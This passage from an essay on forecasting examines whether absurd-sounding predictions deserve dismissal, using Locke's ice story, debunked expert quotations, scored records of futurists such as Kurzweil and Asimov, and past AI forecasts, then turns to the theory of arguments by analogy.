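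The table also supports a weaker version of his complaint, that with these figures people would lose more by overreacting to absurdity than by ignoring it. Somebody who gives every forecast the base rate of 5%, however it sounds, scores slightly better on the absurd-sounding ones than somebody who gives those 1%. Giving them 3.4%, which makes the best possible use of absurdity, improves the score by only 0.004 points.

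The commenter who had objected to the self-selected sample later suggested that the dispute was partly about what "absurd" means. It can mean that a claim seems implausible on its face, or that its probability is below 1% or 0.1%. He thought that seeming implausible was some evidence against a claim, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it could never by itself justify a probability that low for an event far in the future.

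Yudkowsky's claim also seems more plausible when applied to the future as a whole. If 100 absurd-sounding forecasts each have an independent 3.4% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Somebody in 1900 who expected nothing absurd by 2000 would almost certainly have been wrong, but could have rejected each absurd forecast and been right nearly every time. This is a good reason to expect the future to be strange, but not to believe any particular strange forecast.

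### Ice in the tropics

Philosophers argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to computers. John Locke illustrates it with a story in a chapter on probability in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, part of which HackerNoon reprints as *Why Probability Is Important*. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that frozen water would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the other strange stories because the ambassador seemed a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

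Locke thought people should judge a claim partly by how well it fits what they have observed and partly by how many witnesses there are, how honest they are and whether they gain from being believed. An English listener could accept a report of people walking on a frozen river because it fitted what he had seen in other winters. The king of Siam, in Locke's example, had never seen ice, so he had only the Dutch ambassador's word to go on.

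The king's doubts were reasonable, even though he was wrong. Suppose he gave odds of 1 to 999 that water could become that hard, and thought the ambassador was 100 times as likely to say so if it was true as if it was false. The ambassador's word would raise the odds to 100 to 999, or a 9% chance. An equally reliable second witness who had not spoken to the first would raise it to 91%. The king's mistake was to say he was "sure". He could have thought the ambassador was probably lying and still asked the next ship's captain from northern Europe.

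In his essay on miracles, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", and that it naturally took very strong testimony to convince him. But Hume distinguished between a claim that is contrary to experience and one that merely doesn't conform to it. The prince had seen water only in a warm country, so his experience didn't contradict reports that it froze in a Russian winter.

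Hume added that the prince couldn't have predicted ice by extending what he knew. Water stays liquid as it cools, without gradually thickening, until it reaches its freezing point and turns hard. A lifetime of watching it get a little cooler at night would have given him no hint of ice. This is the case Yudkowsky describes, in which a familiar rule stops working outside the range where people learned it.

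A new technology can create conditions that nobody has observed, and ordinary experience is then weak evidence for or against a forecast. Suppose the Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland turned solid in very cold weather had also told him that it sometimes caught fire. The king had never seen water that cold, so he could not have known which story to believe without more witnesses or some ice to examine.

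### Every argument stops somewhere

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why someone who refuses to call anything absurd will soon run into trouble. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether he was falling for absurdity bias, especially since he believes in things others find absurd, such as the risk from AI.

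Alexander replied that he could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. But he would have had to assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could have checked this by studying the cost of other Saudi projects, but then he would have been assuming that they had no secret construction technology. Any argument against such technology would have rested on a further assumption that seemed too obvious to defend, and someone who questions every assumption never reaches a conclusion.

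When he writes for other people, he stops arguing at the first point they accept. None of his readers thought Neom was a good idea, so he could mention it without arguing against it. He thinks skipping the argument is wrong when people really disagree. As a young man, he read a book of bad studies that supposedly proved extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but the sceptics he found mostly laughed at it. They were probably right, but they gave him no way to check.

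Some judgments of absurdity are still better than others. "The Saudis don't have a secret way to build at a tenth of the cost" is a much narrower claim than "that skyscraper is ridiculous", and someone who disagrees with it knows what evidence to look for. Baran likewise got further with people who gave him specific objections, because he could answer them.

Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky's three situations mostly help when someone else has already supplied the facts that contradict our intuition, and don't help someone thinking alone decide when to stop and when to look further. He offers four partial remedies but admits that together they are a mediocre answer.

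One of his suggestions is to practise making forecasts and keep count of the results. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance happen, you are calling things absurd too soon. This works well for elections, but it is slow for forecasts about 2060, and a good record on elections might not carry over to them. He also recommends reconsidering when someone you trust asks you to and has the facts, and occasionally checking something you are completely certain of.

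Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why you are considering the claim at all. If you pick a number between one and a million for no reason, you can dismiss the idea that a random draw will produce it. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government was planning to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why the government would do that. His explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whose subjects are afraid to disagree with him.

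He dislikes this remedy because people can always invent a discreditable motive for a belief they want to reject. Jerry Kaplan's remark that films put the idea of extinction by AI into people's heads is an explanation of this kind. We can also ask why other people, some of whom make money from selling AI, believe there is no danger. Asking why someone holds a belief helps us decide how much weight to give their word, as Locke thought, but only if we ask it about both sides.

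### What hindsight does to both sides

Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge how absurd a forecast sounded once we know what happened. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were. When later asked to recall their answers, most students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened.

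Hindsight can make sceptics trust absurdity too much. Video calls and pocket computers are now so ordinary that it is hard to imagine anyone finding them ridiculous. Suppose that 30 of the 50 true forecasts in the invented example sounded absurd at the time, but people today believe that only 10 did. If their view of the failures stays the same, they will put the likelihood ratio at 0.22 instead of 0.67, and think absurdity is much stronger evidence against a forecast than it was. They may also feel that the internet was always a sensible idea, whereas AI forecasts are far-fetched.

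People who defend strange forecasts have the opposite problem. They know that the invention worked, so the evidence seems obvious and those who doubted it look like fools. *Electronics Pioneer Lee De Forest* (Levine, 1964) introduces the trial as the story of an angry prosecutor who calls a brilliant inventor a charlatan, and of a "so-called worthless device" that turns out to be the most valuable discovery in the history of electronics. A reader wouldn't guess from this introduction that most of the investors' money had never reached the companies.

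These errors don't necessarily cancel out. The best protection is to use what people wrote before they knew the outcome, rather than memoirs from decades later. For example, Joseph Henry explained in a letter to Morse why the telegraph was ready and electric motors were not.

### When to set the feeling aside

A known law should override a feeling of absurdity if it clearly applies to the case and has been tested under similar conditions. So should a demonstration that outsiders can check, such as the news of Frelinghuysen's nomination, which reached Washington by telegraph before the train arrived. Measurements and independent witnesses can also override the feeling if there are enough of them to outweigh the claim's initial improbability. When someone has a specific reason to think ordinary experience no longer applies, as with water freezing in a cold country, the feeling should count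 for less, but the claim still needs evidence of its own.

People sometimes reject a claim for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes a broader "silliness heuristic". People dismiss ideas as silly because the ideas seem wrong or useless, but also because taking them seriously would look foolish or upset their community. When Cambridge researchers planned to study threats to human survival, including AI, newspapers announced a "Terminator centre" and ran pictures of red-eyed robots. The editors would probably have chosen the same pictures whether or not the danger was real, so the pictures have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

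A list of mocked inventors shouldn't override the feeling that a forecast is absurd, because it leaves out the mocked inventors who failed. The forecaster's sincerity shouldn't override it either. De Forest's jurors apparently found him honest, but they still had little idea whether the Audion was any good.

Practical Ethics proposes that the effort we spend on checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how important it would be if true, and how much work we could save later by looking into it now. Its example is a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, with experts who disagree widely about the odds. Most people would pay astronomers to find out more, even if a collision seemed unlikely. Few would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons, though demons might be just as destructive. A forecast of human extinction can therefore be worth investigating at odds that would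 be too low to justify investigating a forecast about shopping. The forecast doesn't become more likely because the outcome would be worse, and large asteroids hit the Earth much less often than small ones.

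## How forecasts fare when the failures are counted

People who defend strange forecasts like to quote experts who scoffed at inventions that later succeeded. They leave out the experts who were right to scoff, and some of the most popular quotations are false.

### Three famous scoffs

Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found a record of the remark. IBM says people garbled something his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said at a shareholders' meeting in 1953. Watson Jr. said that salesmen had taken the plans for one new machine to about 20 customers, expecting five orders, and had got 18. So five was a forecast for a single model, and he mentioned it because demand had exceeded it.

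Even a genuine remark from 1943 might not have been about the future. A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism*, a blog post by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, asked how much demand there was for computers as they existed in 1943, and there was hardly any.

In his report for 1899, Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, described a growing number of patents and asked Congress to encourage inventors. Yet he is supposed to have said that year that everything that could be invented had been invented. The line resembles a joke that the British magazine *Punch* printed at about the same time. It may also come partly from an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote in 1843 that the progress of the arts seemed to herald a time "when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was marvelling at how much people were inventing, and he expected them to continue.

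Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, supposedly wrote in an 1876 memo that the telephone had too many shortcomings to be a serious means of communication, but nobody has produced the memo. There is better evidence that the company's president, William Orton, turned down Alexander Graham Bell's patents, though the reported price of $100,000 comes from recollections long afterwards. By the end of 1877 Western Union had started its own telephone business with rival patents, so if Orton ever thought the telephone worthless, he soon changed his mind.

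### Experts who were wrong about their own subjects

Real mistakes by experts are easy to find. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a nuclear reactor running nine years later, in December 1942. Muehlhauser gives the gap as 18 years, but that is the time to the first reactor that generated electricity, in 1951.

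Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Physicists who fired protons at atoms used far more energy than they got back, because nearly all the protons missed. Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, soon thought of a chain reaction, in which one neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons to split others. But he didn't know which element would do this, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938.

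Wilbur Wright admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. He made the forecast after a summer of glider tests in which the wings gave much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. His forecast had depended partly on bad data, which he was unusually well placed to correct.

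Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, sorted mistakes like these into two groups in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. In a "failure of imagination", a crucial fact is still missing, and Clarke put Rutherford in this group. His examples of a failure of nerve include the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that shooting a rocket at the moon was basically impossible. Bickerton calculated that the most violent explosive had only a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight away from the Earth. His arithmetic was right, but it didn't apply to a rocket, which burns its fuel and leaves it behind, so that only the small part that remains has to escape.

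Clarke's distinction is hard to use in advance, since nobody in 1933 could tell whether the missing fact existed. Muehlhauser has a test that people can apply to themselves. He noticed that some eminent scientists would agree the future was very hard to predict, then immediately say that a particular difficult technology was more than 50 years away. He thinks this is inconsistent, because a confident claim that something is far off is also a prediction.

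Suppose someone thinks a technology has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. To be 90% sure that it won't arrive within 50 years, they must put that chance at about 0.2%. If they put it at 1%, they should be only about 61% sure. Someone who has no idea when the technology will arrive can hardly know that the yearly chance is as low as 0.2%.

Muehlhauser suggests that people mistake ignorance of how to solve a problem for knowledge that the problem is very hard. Ignorance should widen a forecaster's range of dates in both directions, until better evidence narrows it. He cites research in which people gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer, but only 30% to 40% of the ranges did. When the researchers had people estimate the low and high ends in separate steps, the figure rose to nearly 60%.

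A commenter objected that nobody can call these scientists overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser agreed and withdrew the accusation, but still thought their two statements contradicted each other. Another commenter pointed out that pessimism is sometimes justified. For example, we understand what travel near the speed of light would require, and no practical engine comes close.

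Sceptics can also defend themselves without claiming special knowledge. If most imagined inventions don't arrive in any given half-century, it is reasonable to bet against one you know nothing else about. This argument relies on a base rate, so it needs a count of both failed and successful forecasts.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

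The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. It rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. He thinks long-running trends explain the difference, because falling costs let more people experiment, which lowered costs again.

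The economist John Kay reached a similar view of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Somebody in 1966 who extended recent trends in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the only large area where they would have expected too little. Kay also mentions automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible, as forecast, but the forecast that people would adopt them was wrong because people didn't want them.

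AI belongs to the field with the best record, which is a reason to give forecasts about it a higher base rate than forecasts about hibernation. The reason isn't very strong, because the record comes from a single list covering a period when computer chips got cheaper at an unusually steady rate.

Kahn and Wiener were also hugely overconfident, since 45% of the forecasts on their list were accurate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list's estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That is a range from about 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%.

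The 1967 forecasts were still right nearly half the time, though they looked 33 years ahead. That record is more impressive if the forecasts were surprising when they were made, but Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts at the time to find out.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky believes that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, but critics told him that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. To check, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than for predicting correctly. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and ignored their fiction.

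Arb marked each forecast correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. It also recorded whether each forecast was purely about what technology could do or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The table covers forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The column for economy and culture is the total minus the pure technology forecasts.

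| Share correct | All | Technology | Economy and culture | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

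All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. The telegraph's promoters were also wrong about people when they promised an end to war. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), reaches the same conclusion from different examples. Text messages began as a side feature of mobile phones and were an instant success, while the supersonic airliner Concorde was a technical marvel that didn't make enough money.

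Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did much worse, and his correct predictions included that nobody would have invented time travel. Karnofsky calls the three novelists he considers, Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, mediocre but not hopeless. He argues that current AI forecasts deserve more trust because they draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, while the novelists were mostly guessing.

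He chose the writers sensibly, but his choice may still have favoured successful forecasters, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly would have found it harder to stay famous. Some of the scores are also debatable. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score forecasts from one of Asimov's articles by Arb's rules. Of the ten forecasts that both the model and Arb picked out, the model gave seven the same score as Arb did, and it was generally harsher.

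### One list with two very different scores

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much bleaker conclusion. He took the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those who had made enough clear predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

Kurzweil's admirers score his predictions at 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list at 7%. The two scores can't both be reasonable, and a reader who sees only one of them will get a badly misleading idea of the base rate.

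The difference comes partly from how graders treat a prediction with several parts. If it makes five claims and four come true, one grader may call it mostly right and another wrong. Graders may also misread vague predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that these misreadings will usually count against the forecaster, since most random statements about the future are false.

*Assessing Kurzweil* reports the first of two rounds of scoring by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who recruited volunteers to assess predictions that Kurzweil had published in 1999. For those about 2009, the volunteers found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, 34 volunteers assessed 105 predictions. They judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the rest, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions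 for 2019?*

Kurzweil's success rate roughly halved when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty. Accuracy may not always fall so quickly. The three novelists were looking at least 30 years ahead and did better than Kurzweil did at 20, perhaps because he predicted bigger changes. For example, he expected fully convincing virtual touch to be widely available by 2019.

Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to his habit of assuming that growth will accelerate and then rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year annually. According to Luu, the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which couldn't continue forever.

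Luu thinks Karnofsky was far too generous to Kurzweil in calling his record somewhere between mediocre and fine. He also rejects the argument that today's long-range forecasts are better because they state probabilities. He thinks many forecasters now use the same methods as the old futurists and add the probabilities afterwards.

The people Luu rates highly had detailed knowledge of their subject. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's executives in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. But Luu picked these people from memory because he already knew they had done well, so their records don't show how often experts succeed. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had equally good information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

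Luu's highest-scoring forecaster is the economist Bryan Caplan, who won 23 out of 23 bets. Caplan mostly waits for somebody to say something rash and then bets against it. Luu notes that a forecaster using this method would never predict a big change until it was already very likely. Forecasters can always raise their hit rate by choosing safer claims, so the rate means little unless we know how bold the claims were.

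### Did anyone measure absurdity?

Neither these studies nor the Elon University database recorded how absurd each forecast sounded before its outcome was known, so none of them gives a likelihood ratio for absurdity. Albright's panel could express astonishment at a forecast only by giving it the lowest grade for failed forecasts.

Arb's difficulty ratings come closest to measuring how absurd a forecast sounded. A forecast scored 1 if people generally knew it already, 3 if it was speculative but in line with a trend, and 5 if there was no trend to go on. We can use a score of 4 or 5 as a rough stand-in for sounding absurd. Of the 171 correct forecasts, 25 (14.6%) scored 4 or 5, compared with 37 (17.0%) of the 218 incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.86, so a high difficulty score was only slight evidence against a forecast.

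The ratio is 1.6 for Clarke, 1.1 for Asimov and 0.13 for Heinlein. Some of this variation may be chance, because there were only 62 difficult forecasts. The strength of a bold claim as evidence may also depend heavily on how careful the writer is.

We should be cautious about the figure of 0.86 for other reasons. Arb's scorers knew the outcomes, and hindsight may have made the successful forecasts look easier than they were, which would lower the ratio. But the three writers published only what they found believable, so the sample contains no spirit telegraphs or perpetual motion machines. Including such claims would lower the ratio much further. A forecast can also be difficult because it is unusually detailed, even if nobody finds it ridiculous.

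Among these difficult forecasts, 40% came true, or 34% if the ambiguous ones count as failures. Giving every forecast a 1% chance scores worse than saying "I don't know" whenever more than about 15% come true, as they did here. Yudkowsky's complaint about the absurdity heuristic is therefore correct for this sample, but wrong on Luu's figures for Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, whose forecasts came true only 3% to 10% of the time. The verdict depends largely on whose forecasts we count and how strictly we grade them.

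Scored lists also leave out whatever forecasters never thought to mention. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* considers such oversights more damaging than wrong predictions, citing home computers and the web, though Murray Leinster had imagined both.

Warnings are especially hard to score. EUISS describes predictions that failed because people acted on them. Engineers fixed old computer systems before the year 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that people will lose control of AI could fail in the same way and still have been worth giving. The biologist Paul Ehrlich can't use this excuse, because he wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anybody did. They didn't, and he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

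### AI forecasts that came too early

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production was doubling, and later extended it to human thought. He forecast something like the Singularity, concluding that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal production has since grown roughly tenfold, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied it several thousand times.

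The scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence were also too hopeful. In their proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, they expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined this forecast and four other well-known claims about AI, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and poor at judging when AI would arrive.

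Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop and later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 machines still could not do most of it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. They were right that it was feasible, but it took 39 years, about four times as long as they predicted, for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match.

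In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than radiologists did. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology and were struggling to fill vacancies. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

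AI became good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, somebody has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton's claim about the technology was much more accurate than his advice about training, which would have left a hospital that followed it short of staff.

### AI results that forecasters thought improbable

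Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and experts on various subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score.

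An event with a 2.3% chance happens about one time in 43, so a single surprise might be bad luck. But the institute found the same pattern on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows how much probability each group had given to results like those AI systems achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
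| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same improvement in language models lies behind all four mistakes, so they are not independent. Still, they show that people with excellent records on other questions can badly underestimate AI, even when they state probabilities and take care over them. The participants expected faster progress in some climate technologies than occurred, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

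Superforecasters in this same tournament estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They underestimated how well AI would do at the olympiad, but that does not mean they underestimated this risk too. The institute found that participants who were more worried about extinction had not been noticeably more accurate on the short-term questions. Extinction also depends on how people and machines use AI's capabilities, which an olympiad result does not measure.

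The institute said something similar in 2026: recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are standard tests for AI systems, and AI can improve much faster on them than at actual work, as the radiologists found.

EUISS made an overly pessimistic prediction in its own paper about why predictions fail. It wrote that computer translation would "always require input from a human translator", because computers lack humour, context and creativity. People now read unedited machine translations every day, although publishers and courts still have good reasons to employ human translators.

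Some recent forecasts have erred by expecting too much. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. In early 2026 members of the team graded their predictions for 2025. On the measures they could quantify, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years away would take about three.

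Many sceptics would have expected a much lower figure. But the team graded its own work, and 2025 was the least dramatic part of the scenario. The forecasts that people find most absurd are about the later years. Those developments might come late, AI might never do the research by itself, or it might do so without the consequences that the scenario describes.

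## How much an analogy can support

The reply's remaining premise is that AI is like the telegraph and the internet in the relevant respects. Scored lists of old forecasts can't show whether this is true, because someone first has to decide which respects are relevant.

### What makes an analogy strong

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In the reply, the telegraph is the source, AI is the target, and the further feature is that the forecasts about it came true.

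The economist John Maynard Keynes divided analogies into parts in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed the idea in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the properties we know the source and target share, and the negative analogy of those in which we know they differ. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the source that the target may or may not have. A forecaster is always arguing about one of these neutral properties.

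Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. In 1843 John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in another, but there is no correct way to count properties. The telegraph and the internet both carry messages, and anyone who wants a higher count can add that both use codes, cables and electricity. The person who makes the list also usually wants a particular answer, so the properties on it aren't a random sample.

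Irrelevant similarities don't strengthen an analogy, however many there are. The forum post *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. This argument depends only on whether AI might be harmful and whether that is why governments regulate cigarettes, so it doesn't matter that AI contains no nicotine.

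Hesse required that, in the source of an analogy, the shared properties be causally linked to the property a person wants to infer in the target. She also ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to that link. For example, physicists once used the flow of fluids as a model for heat, but on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

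Bartha thinks requiring a known cause is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity he made in his laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its power to kill animals. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting this property with the other twelve, but the evidence that they occurred together was good enough to justify a test.

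Bartha's own account sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. The source must have a clear connection between the shared properties and the inferred one, which can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and there must be no known difference that would break it.

He shows why the connection matters with an argument about Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars is very cold today, so it is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy gives more support to the idea of life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

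The simplest form of the reply about the telegraph fails the first of these conditions. AI forecasts sound absurd, as the telegraph once did, but sounding absurd had nothing to do with why the telegraph worked. It worked because a current could operate a magnet at the far end of a long wire, and it would have worked just as well if every congressman had believed Morse.

A better version of the reply considers why people laughed. Many of the doubters knew little about the evidence in Ferris's report. If people who laugh at AI forecasts are equally unaware of good evidence, their laughter deserves equally little weight. But showing this requires presenting the evidence about AI, and the comparison with the telegraph then adds very little.

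### Explaining, showing what is possible, and giving odds

People use analogies to explain an idea, to show that something is possible, or to estimate how likely it is. An analogy that is good enough for explaining may be useless for estimating.

Explaining requires the least from an analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner describes analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold between different things, even if the things look nothing alike (Gentner, 2025, in *Analogy*). Teachers compare an electric current with water in a pipe because voltage drives a current much as a difference in pressure drives water. The comparison is useful as long as the listener knows which parts to ignore, such as the fact that water runs out of a cut pipe.

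To show that something is possible, we need a real case with the feature that made people doubt it. The telegraph is enough to refute the claim that nothing so absurd ever comes true. But it didn't do a scientist's job, so it can't refute the claim that no machine could.

Bartha describes a related use, in which an analogy shows that an idea is plausible enough to investigate. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." French experimenters made it in 1752 and drew sparks from an iron rod during a storm. The philosopher Thomas Reid also drew a modest conclusion in 1785. Because other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, he thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have inhabitants. Mill gave the argument little weight because people knew so little about the planets.

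To estimate a probability, we normally need a group of past cases, including the failures, and some reason to think the new case belongs with them. One case can be enough when we already know that all cases of that kind behave alike. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample can be confident about the next sample of the same substance. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that one transformative technology will behave like another.

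Everyone in this debate already knows that the telegraph worked, so under Bayes's rule, mentioning it again gives them no new evidence. It may usefully remind them of something they overlooked when they set their prior odds, but it doesn't establish what those odds should be.

### Forecasting the internet from the telegraph

We can test the telegraph as a guide by using it to predict something that has already happened. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 knew the history of the telegraph but nothing about computers, and somebody told her that a new communications network would soon link most homes and offices in rich countries. What would she have got right?

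*The Victorian Internet* (1998), a history of the telegraph by the journalist Tom Standage, has plenty of material for this test. Standage wrote in the preface that the nineteenth century had no televisions, aeroplanes or computers. "There was, however, an Internet," he added (quoted in the blog post *The Victorian internet*, 2013). Smithsonian magazine's *Review of ‘The Victorian Internet’* mentions fortunes made and lost in start-up companies, incompatible systems, romances over the wires and arguments about government control. Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* adds new crimes and fears of information overload.

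The table sets out some forecasts that she could have made by assuming that the internet would repeat the telegraph's history.

| With the telegraph | Forecast for the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals found new ways to cheat people | There will be new kinds of fraud | Right |
| People worried about too much information | They will worry about it again | Right |
| Investors made fortunes and lost them in a crash | There will be a boom and a crash | Right |
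| Large organisations could control distant branches | Companies will manage work across continents | Right |
| Wars continued | Wars will continue | Right |
| News agencies and newspapers flourished | Newspapers will flourish | Wrong |
| Trained operators sent the messages | Users will need trained operators | Wrong |
| Customers paid by the word | Long messages and films will cost too much | Wrong |
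| Most people seldom sent a telegram | Most people will seldom go online | Wrong |

The correct forecasts mostly followed from the fact that both networks let people far apart exchange messages quickly. This let swindlers reach more victims and managers give orders to distant offices. *Telegraph and the Internet*, an onfocus blog post about Standage's book, considers this central control one of the telegraph's biggest effects and says it made transnational corporations possible.

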